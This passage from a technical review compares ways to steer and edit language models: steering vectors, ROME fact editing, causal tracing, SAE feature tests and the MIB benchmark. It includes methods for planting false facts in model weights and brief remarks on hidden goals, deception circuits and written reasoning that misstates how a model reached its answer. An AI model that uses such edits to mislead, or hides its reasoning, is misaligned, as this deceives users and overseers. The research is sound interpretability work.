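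1. They described altruistic responses in a sentence and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 50 moral dilemmas.
2. They put each dilemma to Qwen with five instructions that encouraged altruism and five that discouraged it, which made 500 prompts.
3. GPT-4.1-mini rated how altruistic each response was from 0 to 100. They kept only the pairs in which the response meant to be altruistic scored at least 50 and the other scored less.
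4. They averaged the activations over each response's tokens, subtracted one from the other in each pair, and averaged the differences.

Sun and Zhang then added the vector at layer 20 of 28 while the model played simple economic games. In one game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with a strength of 3. Steering away from altruism worked less well, and beyond a strength of −2 the model gave more money. They suggest that selfishness may not be the exact opposite of altruism in activation space. At extreme strengths, the model's stated reasons stopped matching its choices, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

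The model's wording also changed more than its actions. In a game about compensating someone for a past loss, the altruism rating tripled between strengths 0 and 5, but the amount offered rose by only half. In a game about trust, a forgiveness vector made the model sound more forgiving, but it chose less forgiving actions. An evaluation that rated only the tone of the replies would have missed this.

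Steering also adds little to some traits that a model already expresses strongly. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to build steering vectors for 53 traits in two models. They called a trait "natural" if the model already scored at least 70 out of 100 for it and steering added no more than 10 points, and "steerable" if it started below 70 and gained at least 10. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 were natural and one met neither definition. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable, 29 were natural and 5 met neither definition, and the method produced no vector for the remaining trait. The "natural" label partly reflects the scale, since a trait that starts at 95 can't gain more than 5 points.

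Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen3-8B towards two traits at once, testing all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. Some pairs of steerable traits interfered with each other, and both scores fell by more than 20 points. This never happened when one of the traits was natural.

Weakening a bad trait may not produce the good behaviour a developer wants. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) studied models that give personal advice, where a good adviser sometimes has to disagree. It reports that steering against sycophancy raised the share of replies with warranted pushback only from 16% to 20%. Steering with a direction built from examples of constructive pushback raised that share to 39%, but unwarranted pushback also rose, from 1% to 5%.

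### AxBench

Most early steering studies tested a few methods on a few behaviours. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen methods on 500 concepts taken from the published labels of SAE features for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each method had to make the model include a concept in its replies to ordinary, unrelated instructions. For each concept, the researchers used five instructions to choose among 14 steering strengths and another five to test the method.

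A language model judged every reply on three questions, each with a score of 0, 1 or 2: does it include the concept, does it address the instruction, and is it fluent? The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0. Jørgensen and Hansen give two examples from their use of the benchmark. With an "alcohol" feature switched on, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. This reply scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, or 1.5 overall. With a "China" feature, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. This reply scored 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0.

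Wu and colleagues also tested how well the methods detect a concept in a text. The table gives scores averaged over two layers in each model. The detection scores are AUROC values.

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuned changes to activations) | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA (fine-tuning of small added matrices) | 0.615 | – |
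| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Direction of a linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting, which put an instruction about the concept before the user's request, scored more than five times as high as SAE steering. Its lead was larger in the bigger model, where it scored about 1.07. Difference of means, which needs only 144 labelled examples, also scored higher than SAE steering.

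The probe results show that a direction can detect a concept very well and still be nearly useless for producing it. A probe is trained only to separate two sets of activations, and its weights can do this partly by cancelling out unrelated variation, so adding them to an activation doesn't necessarily add the concept. For the same reason, choosing the SAE feature that best detected each concept greatly improved detection but didn't improve steering.

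### The 2026 reply

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels partly explain the SAEs' low scores. In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen tested this by labelling the features differently. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature in two layers of Gemma-2-9B, they measured how often it was active in each post and how well this predicted each tag. They dropped rare tags and features that seemed to have little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches.

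On several forums, steering with these features matched the LoRA baseline from AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen plot their scores instead of listing them, but in the two layers of this model that Wu and colleagues tested, LoRA had scored 0.602 and 0.580, and the original SAE method 0.191 and 0.140. The best groups of features therefore did three to four times as well as the original SAE method. They still trailed prompting, which had scored 1.075 and 1.072 and did even better with the simpler tags.

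The reply shows that some SAE features steer well, which the AxBench average had hidden. But it tests a different ability from AxBench. Wu and colleagues fixed the list of concepts first and then looked for matching features, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts for which they had found a good feature. A developer with a particular concept in mind may not find a good feature for it. The method also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

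Jørgensen and Hansen say that they chose a separate steering strength for each feature, while AxBench used a single strength for all features. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept in AxBench, so strength selection is unlikely to explain the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a form of "controlled damage" and see it as more useful for research than for products.

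The newest broad comparison also favours prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models, with 15 measures that included mathematics, general knowledge, bias and truthfulness. No activation steering method made the models express the concepts more strongly than prompting did without causing more side effects. One method that learns when to steer raised concept expression by 1.30 points on a two-point scale in the larger model, but lowered scores on the normalised side-effect measures by an average of 0.12.

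Prompting doesn't outperform steering on every task, though. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) compares the two on seven target question types, and steering matched the target better on at least five. Steering also has a continuous strength setting, which a written instruction lacks.

### Fluency and other side effects

Stronger steering usually produces more of the target behaviour until the text starts to become incoherent. Coherence can drop abruptly. In one experiment in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 replies from Qwen3.5-27B were coherent at strength 1, but only 63 were coherent at strength 3 and 4 at strength 5. The researchers steered the first 16 layers together, so these strengths can't be compared with those in a study that steers one layer.

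Standard benchmarks can miss the early stages of this breakdown. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that replies from a steered Qwen2.5-7B became incoherent before its score on an instruction-following test fell. The replies also became incoherent at lower steering strengths when the researchers amplified a persona than when they suppressed one.

One partial remedy is to restore the activation's original length after steering:

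h″ = h′ × ‖h‖ / ‖h′‖

This keeps the new direction but prevents the activation from growing. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) combines this with a limit on how far the activation can move along the steering direction, and reports a consistent benefit.

Steering can change a model's behaviour in unwanted ways even when the text stays fluent. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) built difference-of-means vectors for 67 behaviours in three models and measured how steering each behaviour affected the others. They discarded the 15 to 20 vectors per model that didn't reliably change their target behaviour, and used only steering strengths that left the text intact. Among the remaining pairs of steered and measured behaviours, 33% to 50% showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The typical effect was a modest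 0.20–0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, but random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points.

Many of these side effects came from one general shift between elaborate and terse replies, but others were harder to predict. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between the two vectors can't predict this difference, because it is the same whichever vector is used for steering. Across all the behaviours, similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A steering vector with low similarity to a safety-related direction may therefore still change safety behaviour.

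Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how a vector would change later layers and applying probes to the result. Without steering the model, they correctly predicted in 68–78% of cases whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease.

### Uneven effects and weak transfer

Steering that helps on average can still backfire on many prompts. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) measured how steering changed the logit difference between two answers on several dozen datasets. Steering helped on average, but it shifted the difference in the wrong direction for 29–43% of samples, depending on the type of prompt used to build the vector. A follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), reports that this share ranges from 3% to 50% across individual datasets.

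The vectors worked better when the differences between individual training pairs pointed in similar directions. This makes sense, because an average of differences that point in many directions describes none of them well. A researcher can check how similar the directions are before steering the model.

Steering can also become more harmful in a new setting even when it still has the intended effect. Yang and colleagues built their interventions with English data and tested them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The target concept often still appeared in these languages, but relevance and fluency fell further than in English. Similarly, *CANS* (2026) reports that methods designed for one behaviour sometimes achieved little when applied to others, or badly damaged the model's general abilities.

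Transfer between versions of a model can work better. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took vectors from early stages of a model's training and used them to steer the finished chat model. Most still worked, but for one trait, vectors taken before the model had read 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect.

### Editing a fact with ROME

Steering has to be applied every time the model runs. Changing the weights is permanent, but requires choosing which weights to change. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first tried to find where a model recalls a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They used causal tracing, the version of patching that uses random noise. In the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", they add noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" so that the model no longer predicts "Seattle".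 They then restore one activation from the normal run and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. MLPs accounted for most of the effect at that token, which suggested that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about the subject.

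Meng and colleagues then developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes the second matrix W of a single MLP. They treat W as a memory that turns a key k, the neuron activations at the subject's last token, into a value Wk, which the MLP adds to the residual stream. To change a fact, they use gradient descent to find a value v* that makes the model give the new answer, then change W so that the subject's key k* produces v*:

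Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*) uᵀ / (uᵀk*), where u = C⁻¹k*

C summarises which keys occur in ordinary text and steers the change away from common ones.

For a small example, let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that every key produces itself. We want the key (1, 1) to produce (3, 1). The formula gives

Ŵ = [2 1; 0 1]

with a semicolon between the rows, and Ŵ(1, 1) is (3, 1) as required. The key (1, −1) is at right angles to the edited key and still produces (1, −1). But (1, 0) partly overlaps with it and now produces (2, 0) instead of (1, 0). An edit can therefore spill over to other subjects with similar keys.

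On 7,500 false facts, ROME made the false answer more probable than the true one every time, and on 96.4% of paraphrases. For related subjects whose answers should not have changed, the correct answer was still more probable on 75.4% of prompts, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also succeeded every time, but the correct answer was more probable on only 40.4% of prompts about related subjects. ROME also made the text somewhat less fluent, which the automatic measure missed. Human raters found text from a more restrained version of fine-tuning more fluent.

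A successful edit doesn't mean the model has learned the new fact in the way a person would. Meng and colleagues point out that editing what follows "The Space Needle is in" doesn't change the answer to a question about Seattle's landmarks. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) confirms that ROME does much worse on such reversals and on synonyms. The same paper uses ROME to make GPT-2 XL continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are". Since ROME can edit grammar as well as facts, a successful edit is weak evidence that it has found a special store of knowledge.

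### Does tracing show where to edit?

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where the model stores facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this one fact at a time. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and found that many seemed to be stored outside the layers that ROME usually edits. They then edited each fact at nine different layers.

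Edits to a layer did not work better on facts that tracing located there. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Always editing an early-to-middle layer, without tracing, would have worked just as well.

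Hase and colleagues found the same pattern when they scored the edits on paraphrases and related subjects instead. This counts against the objection that the edits worked so well at almost every layer that tracing had little variation left to explain. Even when they redesigned the edit to resemble tracing as closely as possible, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

Their explanation is that an edit to one layer can override information that other layers contribute. Tracing is used to find the activations that carry a fact in a normal run, and these can be in different places from where an edit would be effective. The tracing results could therefore be correct and still be a poor guide to editing. The results had some practical value, since editing at the subject's last token does work better on average than editing at other tokens.

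Later work mostly supports Hase and colleagues. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites tests on other models that reached the same conclusion, and proposes using gradients to choose the layer instead. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) shows that tracing can be unstable even for one fact. Tracing placed the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt.

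*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests models that can fill in text in any order. In one model, LLaDA, tracing scores and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits still worked in later layers where tracing scores were low. These correlations compare layers, so even 0.98 doesn't show that tracing can identify the best layer for editing an individual fact.

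Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit, as *Moir* (2026) does for six models, but the choice may not matter much. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared three choices on Gemma 3. Edits to the last three layers succeeded 94.77% of the time, compared with 95.22% for layers chosen by tracing and 96.00% for layers chosen separately for each input.

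Finding the mechanism may help more when the goal is a robust edit. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) separates the parts of a model that look up a fact about a subject from the later parts that extract the answer. Causal tracing tended to select the extraction parts, which have large effects on the output. Edits to the lookup parts held up better when the researchers asked for the same fact in a different form.

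## Do the three families agree about the same behaviour?

The three families gave consistent results on verb agreement in Pythia-1B, but were less consistent on factual recall, where causal tracing did not reliably show where to edit. Such disagreements are hard to interpret when the tests differ in what they change and what they measure.

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) applies several tests to the same features. Its main case is a pair of SAE features for Gemma 2 2B that Ferrando and colleagues published in 2025. One is more active on names the model can recall facts about, and the other, the "unknown entity" feature, is more active on names it can't. The behaviour is abstention, meaning the model doesn't answer a question such as "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?" and instead, for example, expresses uncertainty or denies that the film exists. An obvious hypothesis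 is that the model uses the "unknown entity" feature to determine when to abstain.

### Four claims about a feature

Che and Li separate four claims that are easy to confuse.

| Claim | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The feature tracks the concept | Check that it separates the two kinds of input on new examples |
| Control | Changing the feature changes the behaviour | Steer, and compare the feature's new value with its natural range |
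| Sufficiency | The feature's natural values reproduce the behaviour | Installation |
| Use | The model's own computation depends on the feature | Removal or downstream rescue |

Natural values are those that a feature takes on ordinary prompts. To test the last two claims, Che and Li pair a question about a known entity, c₀, with a similar question about an unknown one, c₁. The feature's natural values on the two prompts are Z₀ and Z₁, and Y(c, z) is the behaviour on prompt c when the feature has the value z. The natural contrast is the difference that the feature is supposed to explain:

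Δ = average of (Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀))

Installation copies Z₁ into the prompt about the known entity, and removal copies Z₀ into the prompt about the unknown one. Each result is a share of the natural contrast:

installation = average of (Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)) / Δ

removal = average of (Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)) / Δ

Downstream rescue starts with an edit earlier in the model that changes both the feature and the behaviour. The researchers then restore the feature's natural value but leave the earlier edit in place. If Y_U is the behaviour after the earlier edit and Y_R is the behaviour after the restoration, then

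rescue = average of (Y_R − Y_U) / average of (Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y_U)

For example, in Llama 3.1 8B, Che and Li tested a difference-of-means direction between unknown and known entities instead of an SAE feature. Over 400 pairs, Llama abstained on 120 questions about known entities and 299 about unknown ones, a contrast of 179. Installing the direction raised abstentions on known entities from 120 to 280, a score of 160/179, or 0.89. Removing it only lowered abstentions on unknown entities from 299 to 287, a score of 12/179, or 0.07. The earlier edit lowered abstentions on unknown entities from 299 to 249, and restoring the direction brought them back up to 262, so rescue scored 13/50, or 0.26.

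Che and Li measure how much the model uses a part by taking the larger of its removal and rescue scores. Either test alone can miss a part that the model uses, as the max and min models illustrated.

### Strong steering, weak natural effects

Che and Li reproduced the usual evidence for the two entity features. On 800 held-out entities, the known-entity feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-entity feature with 0.745. They then steered with the unknown-entity feature as Ferrando and colleagues had, adding a vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector at each token from the entity's last one to the end of the prompt. Abstention on 400 questions about unknown entities rose from 33% to 79%, as judged by a language model. The original study's string-matching rule would have given 92% instead of 79%.

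A second experiment changed the feature only at the entity's last token. On 400 other questions about unknown entities, the model abstained 37.0% of the time without any edit. Setting the feature to 15.5, near the top of its natural range, changed that rate by 1.5 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting it to 117.8, the value that steering had produced, raised the rate by 12.0 points, but the feature's highest natural value on these questions was 31.7.

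The fair comparison is between 1.5 and 12.0 points. Comparing the 1.5 points with the 46 points from steering would overstate the importance of the natural range, because the steering also changed more tokens.

The known-entity feature failed a different test. Some things have both a common name and a rare one, such as the game "Battlefield Play4Free", or "BFP4F". On 500 such pairs, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when the question used the common name. Copying the whole residual stream vector from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt, at a single layer and token, raised accuracy by 10.6 points. Copying only the known-entity feature's value lowered it by 0.2 points. The information was therefore present at that layer and token, but this feature didn't carry it.

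Despite these weak results, natural values can be large enough to matter. When Che and Li set a refusal direction to its average value on prompts that instructed the model to refuse, refusals rose by 29 points.

### When installation and removal disagree

Che and Li also ran their tests on the verb-agreement features that Marks and colleagues had found in Pythia-70M. They treated 147 of these features, spread over all six layers, as one set. The published test sentences reused nouns from the original study, so Che and Li wrote new sentences.

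| What the researchers changed | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-entity SAE feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-entity SAE feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |

The directions in Llama and Gemma show opposite patterns. In Llama, installing the direction's value is almost enough to make the model abstain, but removing it doesn't stop the model from abstaining. Other tokens or layers may carry the same information, or later layers may compensate for the removal. In Gemma, removal has a much larger effect than installation, which suggests that abstaining also requires something the direction doesn't carry. A researcher who ran only one of the two tests would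 rank the models differently depending on which one they ran.

The figures for the SAE features come from small counts. The 0.12 comes from a net gain of five abstentions in 148 prompts, and its 95% interval runs from −0.10 to 0.34. This is good evidence that the feature doesn't carry most of the contrast, but it could carry anything from none of it to about a third. Without a rescue test, the removal figures are only a lower bound on how much the model uses these features.

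The agreement features had an easier test because the edit covered 147 features in every layer, including the last, at the token where the model predicts the verb. The entity edits changed only one feature or direction, at one token in one layer. The breadth of an edit can greatly affect the result. Setting the refusal direction to zero at one place lowered refusals by 5 points, while ablating it at every layer and token lowered them by 45.

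The results also depend on how researchers write a value into the model. The agreement results in the table come from adding the requested change along each feature's decoder direction. Because these directions overlap, the SAE's encoder then returns slightly different values from those requested. Che and Li also searched for a change to the residual stream that made the encoder return almost exactly the requested values. With this change, removal stayed high, at 0.98, but installation fell to 0.80 and rescue to 0.56. Later layers take the residual stream as input, not the encoder's output, so an edit that matches the requested values more closely in the encoder can have less of the intended effect on the model.

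The study's largest model has 8 billion parameters, and the features cover only two behaviours apart from the refusal control. The results show that the families can disagree, but not how often.

### Directions that detect but don't control

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a similar gap between discovery and intervention. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about invented entities ("What is the capital of Norlandia?") and real ones. A linear probe separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onwards. The difference-of-means direction also separated the two groups perfectly, but steering with it made the model refuse less often and make up more answers. One SAE feature was active on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones, yet amplifying it by up to 50 times didn't change how often the model refused.

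Directions built from the output matrix worked better. The detection direction was the average vector for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" minus the average for confident ones such as "The". Steering along it cut made-up answers from about 70% to 40%. A refusal direction was built in the same way from words such as "cannot". The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. The similarity stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models and was almost the same before and after chat training.

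Galeone and colleagues' word lists may explain much of this consistency, which they treat as a finding about language models. Both directions add "I" and subtract "The", while "It" has opposite signs in the two. If the word vectors were equally long and at right angles to one another, these three shared words alone would produce a cosine of 0.11 between the two directions.

The researchers found that the cosine doesn't predict whether steering will work. They also studied whether the model wraps JSON, a data format, in code-block marks. A direction built from the output vectors for the two possible opening symbols detected the marks and, when added to the residual stream, removed them every time. A second direction, built from activations, was almost at right angles to the first. Two directions can therefore detect the same thing and have little in common, so the angle between one detector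 and one steering direction is weak evidence about control.

It isn't clear whether rotating the detection direction by 15 degrees towards refusal helped. With the rotated direction, refusals on harder questions about invented entities rose from 40% to 73% for obvious fakes and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, with one new error on 55 real questions. But this test didn't include the unrotated direction. In a preliminary test on 20 invented entities, the model refused 85% of the time with the original direction and 90% with the rotated one, a difference of one question.

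A direction that detects a behaviour can also help cause it, even in this model. Che and Li's known–unknown direction for Gemma was also a difference of means, and removing it eliminated 0.61 of the natural contrast. They used different questions and stayed within the direction's natural range, and either choice could explain the different result.

### MIB, a shared benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares many methods using the same prompts and counterfactuals for each task. The tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, and the four models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark has one track for circuits and another for causal variables.

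In the circuit track, each method ranks the model's edges or nodes. The benchmark keeps the top share k, replaces everything else with counterfactual activations, and computes faithfulness f(k) as in earlier circuit studies. It repeats this for ten values of k from 0.1% to 100% and combines the results in two ways:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

Both integrals run from k = 0 to k = 1. If f were 1.3 at every size, CPR (the circuit performance ratio) would be 1.3 and CMD (the circuit–model distance) would be 0.3. A high CPR means the method finds parts that help with the task. A CMD near zero means the method's circuits behave like the full model, which requires including the parts that push towards wrong answers.

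EAP-IG, the version of edge attribution patching that uses integrated gradients, did best on average on both measures. On indirect object identification in Llama, its CMD (lower is better) was 0.01, compared with 0.29 for attribution patching on whole nodes and 0.74 for a random ranking. Patching whole nodes probably did worse than EAP-IG because keeping a node means keeping all its outgoing edges.

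Surprisingly, exact patching of every edge didn't always score best. On indirect object identification, its CMD was 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where EAP-IG scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for exact patching because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. Another possible reason is that the effects of single edges, even when measured exactly, may not predict the effect of changing many edges together.

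The causal variable track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a given variable, such as the position of the correct answer in a list. It scores methods by interchange intervention accuracy. Distributed alignment search learns a subspace for the variable. The other methods start with a fixed set of units, such as SAE features, and train a mask to select the useful ones. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, averaged across layers for four of the variables.

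| Method | Answer position, multiple choice (Gemma-2) | Answer position, science questions (Gemma-2) | A city's country (Llama-3.1) | Carrying the one in addition (Llama-3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 77 | 76 | 58 | 54 |
| Mask over raw entries of the residual stream | 63 | 63 | 53 | 47 |
| Mask over principal components | 52 | 64 | 48 | 37 |
| Mask over SAE features | 51 | 54 | 50 | 38 |
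| Whole activation | 44 | 43 | 47 | 35 |

Learned subspaces usually scored highest, as expected, because distributed alignment search trains its directions on the same kind of swap that the benchmark scores. The SAE result is more informative because the masks had the same training signal whichever units they selected from. SAE features generally did no better than the raw entries of the residual stream, which have no special status in a transformer. This agrees with AxBench, where SAE features also did poorly on concepts the researchers had chosen in advance.

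Low scores don't always mean that the method failed. All the methods scored near chance on the carry-the-one variable in Gemma-2, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may not have this variable.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reports the results of an open competition on the benchmark. Three teams entered the circuit track. One team averaged the scores of several methods, which raised CPR on indirect object identification in GPT-2 from 1.85 for EAP-IG to 2.43. Another team resampled the training prompts and dropped edges whose effects kept changing sign. This improved several scores but worsened CMD on multiple-choice questions in Llama, from 0.14 for EAP-IG to 0.45. The learned ranking from Arora and colleagues has since taken the lead on this track.

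Only one team entered the causal variable track. It added nonlinear functions to distributed alignment search, which raised the score for a city's country in Llama from 58 to 70 but did not change the score for carrying the one. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough nonlinear method can find variables that the model doesn't contain, as complex probes can. They call for more controls before anyone treats these gains as discoveries about the model.

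### Matching claims to evidence

Two position papers from 2026 argue that researchers often claim more than their methods can show. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

- Association: do certain activations go together with refusals?
- Intervention: does changing those activations change how often the model refuses?
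- Counterfactual: on this particular prompt, which the model answered, would a different activation have made it refuse?

Evidence at one level doesn't support claims at the next. An accurate probe can't show that a layer causes refusals, and patching the layer can't show that it is *the* refusal mechanism. Joshi and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state exactly what quantity they are estimating and which other explanations would produce the same evidence.

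In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 185 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of cases, the wording could suggest a higher level than the method reached. Language models did the labelling, and the rules automatically placed words such as "encodes" and "represents" at the highest level, although many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can read something. The figure therefore measures ambiguous wording, and Joshi and colleagues say it shouldn't count as evidence against the findings themselves.

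The hierarchy may also make some counterfactual claims look harder to test than they are. A researcher can run a model twice on the same prompt and change one activation the second time, whereas a doctor can't give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at the same moment. The hard part is deciding what to hold fixed, for instance whether to let later layers compensate.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, focus on the assumptions that connect a result to a causal conclusion. A circuit claim based on patching assumes that the circuit includes every relevant route, that the patch doesn't activate dormant routes, and that the metric captures the behaviour. A claim based on SAE features assumes that those features are the model's own units. Lin and Liu want every paper that makes a causal claim to do five things:

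1. Say in the abstract that the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section.
4. Test the core assumptions, or say what finding would count against them.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

Their audit of ten well-known papers found that none had a section on assumptions. Half of the papers treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions this requires. A second audit, of 30 papers, is much weaker evidence because the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show whether the main text has such a section.

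One of Lin and Liu's main examples is also a little unfair. They criticise Wang and colleagues for not stating the assumption that the indirect object circuit includes every causal route. But Wang and colleagues had tested their circuit for completeness and reported that it failed the test, so they had done much of what Lin and Liu ask for without using the terms of causal inference.

Stating assumptions wouldn't settle how large an effect has to be before activations are called sufficient. In the study of AI-written text, Blicharz and Grunwald copied the selected activations from AI texts into human ones. They call these activations sufficient to drive the probe's verdict because the verdict changed about 10 to 16 times as often as with random activations, but it changed for only 1% to 8% of the texts. Reporting the effect as a share of the natural contrast, as Che and Li do, would show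 such differences in what "sufficient" means.

### Control without a full mechanism

Someone who only wants to change a model's behaviour may see little need for this. Joshi and colleagues discuss a version of this view from Nanda and colleagues (2025). Nanda and colleagues propose choosing a measurable task that would bring researchers closer to an ultimate goal, then judging methods by their success on it. Several results support this proposal. Prompting outperformed most steering methods on AxBench although nobody had traced how it worked, and Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing hadn't located them.

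Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is weak evidence about other conditions unless it rules out explanations that would pass the test and fail elsewhere. They point to SAE probes that did worse on new data. But DeepMind's team found that its own SAE probes had this weakness, and that ordinary probes did well, just by testing both on new data, without knowing the mechanism. Joshi and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not yet shown that their framework can predict such failures.

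Their argument is stronger when nobody can test the conditions that matter, such as a jailbreak that doesn't exist yet. Then the only reason to expect a method to keep working is that it seems to act on something the model relies on, and steering results alone don't show that. For example, the unknown-entity feature steered Gemma strongly, although its natural values had little effect.

That weakness may not matter to a developer who only wants the model to abstain more often. The developer would need to know how many correct answers the same steering suppresses, and the rise from 33% to 79% doesn't measure this because it covers only questions about unknown entities. Lin and Liu's rules wouldn't require an account of the mechanism here either, since they exempt papers that describe results without making causal claims. However, "this vector makes the model abstain" is itself a causal claim,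 so it needs evidence about the prompts, steering strengths and side effects, though not proof that the model normally uses the vector.

Joshi and colleagues accept that different tasks require different amounts of knowledge about the model's internal variables. In their scheme, a classifier requires only a representation in which the classes remain linearly separable. Steering requires the right subspace, even if the individual directions within it are uncertain. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires the most, because the researcher has to separate that piece from everything stored alongside it.

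## How does a practitioner choose a method for a given behaviour?

It makes sense to write down the intended claim before choosing a method, because different claims need different evidence. A developer who wants a chatbot to make up fewer answers can stop when a change works on realistic questions and does little harm elsewhere. A researcher who wants to know why the chatbot makes up answers may start from the same prompts, but has to show what the model does when nobody interferes with it.

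### From the claim to the evidence

In Che and Li's terms, detecting a state such as harmful intent requires only association, changing a behaviour requires control, and explaining it requires evidence of use.

The hardest claim for a practitioner to prove is that a model lacks something, such as a dangerous capability or a hidden goal. Behavioural tests can reveal a capability but can't prove its absence, so Barez and colleagues list absence among the claims that most need mechanistic analysis. But their discussion of risks suggests that this analysis can't yet prove absence either. They imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception, although one could be in the other 70%.

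### Prompts, written reasoning and behavioural tests

Before recording any activations, it is worth running the model on a few hundred prompts and counting how often the behaviour occurs. This takes little effort and supplies the prompts for later experiments. Sometimes it also makes further investigation unnecessary. For example, if a chatbot flatters users only when its system prompt tells it to be supportive, someone can edit the system prompt.

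When the goal is to change a behaviour, prompting is the natural first attempt because it beat every steering method on AxBench. But models follow instructions less reliably in long conversations, and anyone who gets around an instruction can still use the unwanted capability. Prompting also works poorly on models that haven't learned to follow instructions. Wang and colleagues, who built the Mechanist system, report a case in which amplifying selected attention heads in three Pythia models improved accuracy by 3.5% to 15.3%, while a hint in the prompt improved it by 0.1% to 3.1%.

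Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it takes only minutes. But the text may be plausible without describing how the model reached its answer, because models learn from the way people explain themselves. A behavioural test can help check the stated reasoning. If a model writes that it rejected a loan application because of the applicant's low income, we can raise the income and run the model again. If it still rejects the application, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

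### The pragmatic and ambitious positions

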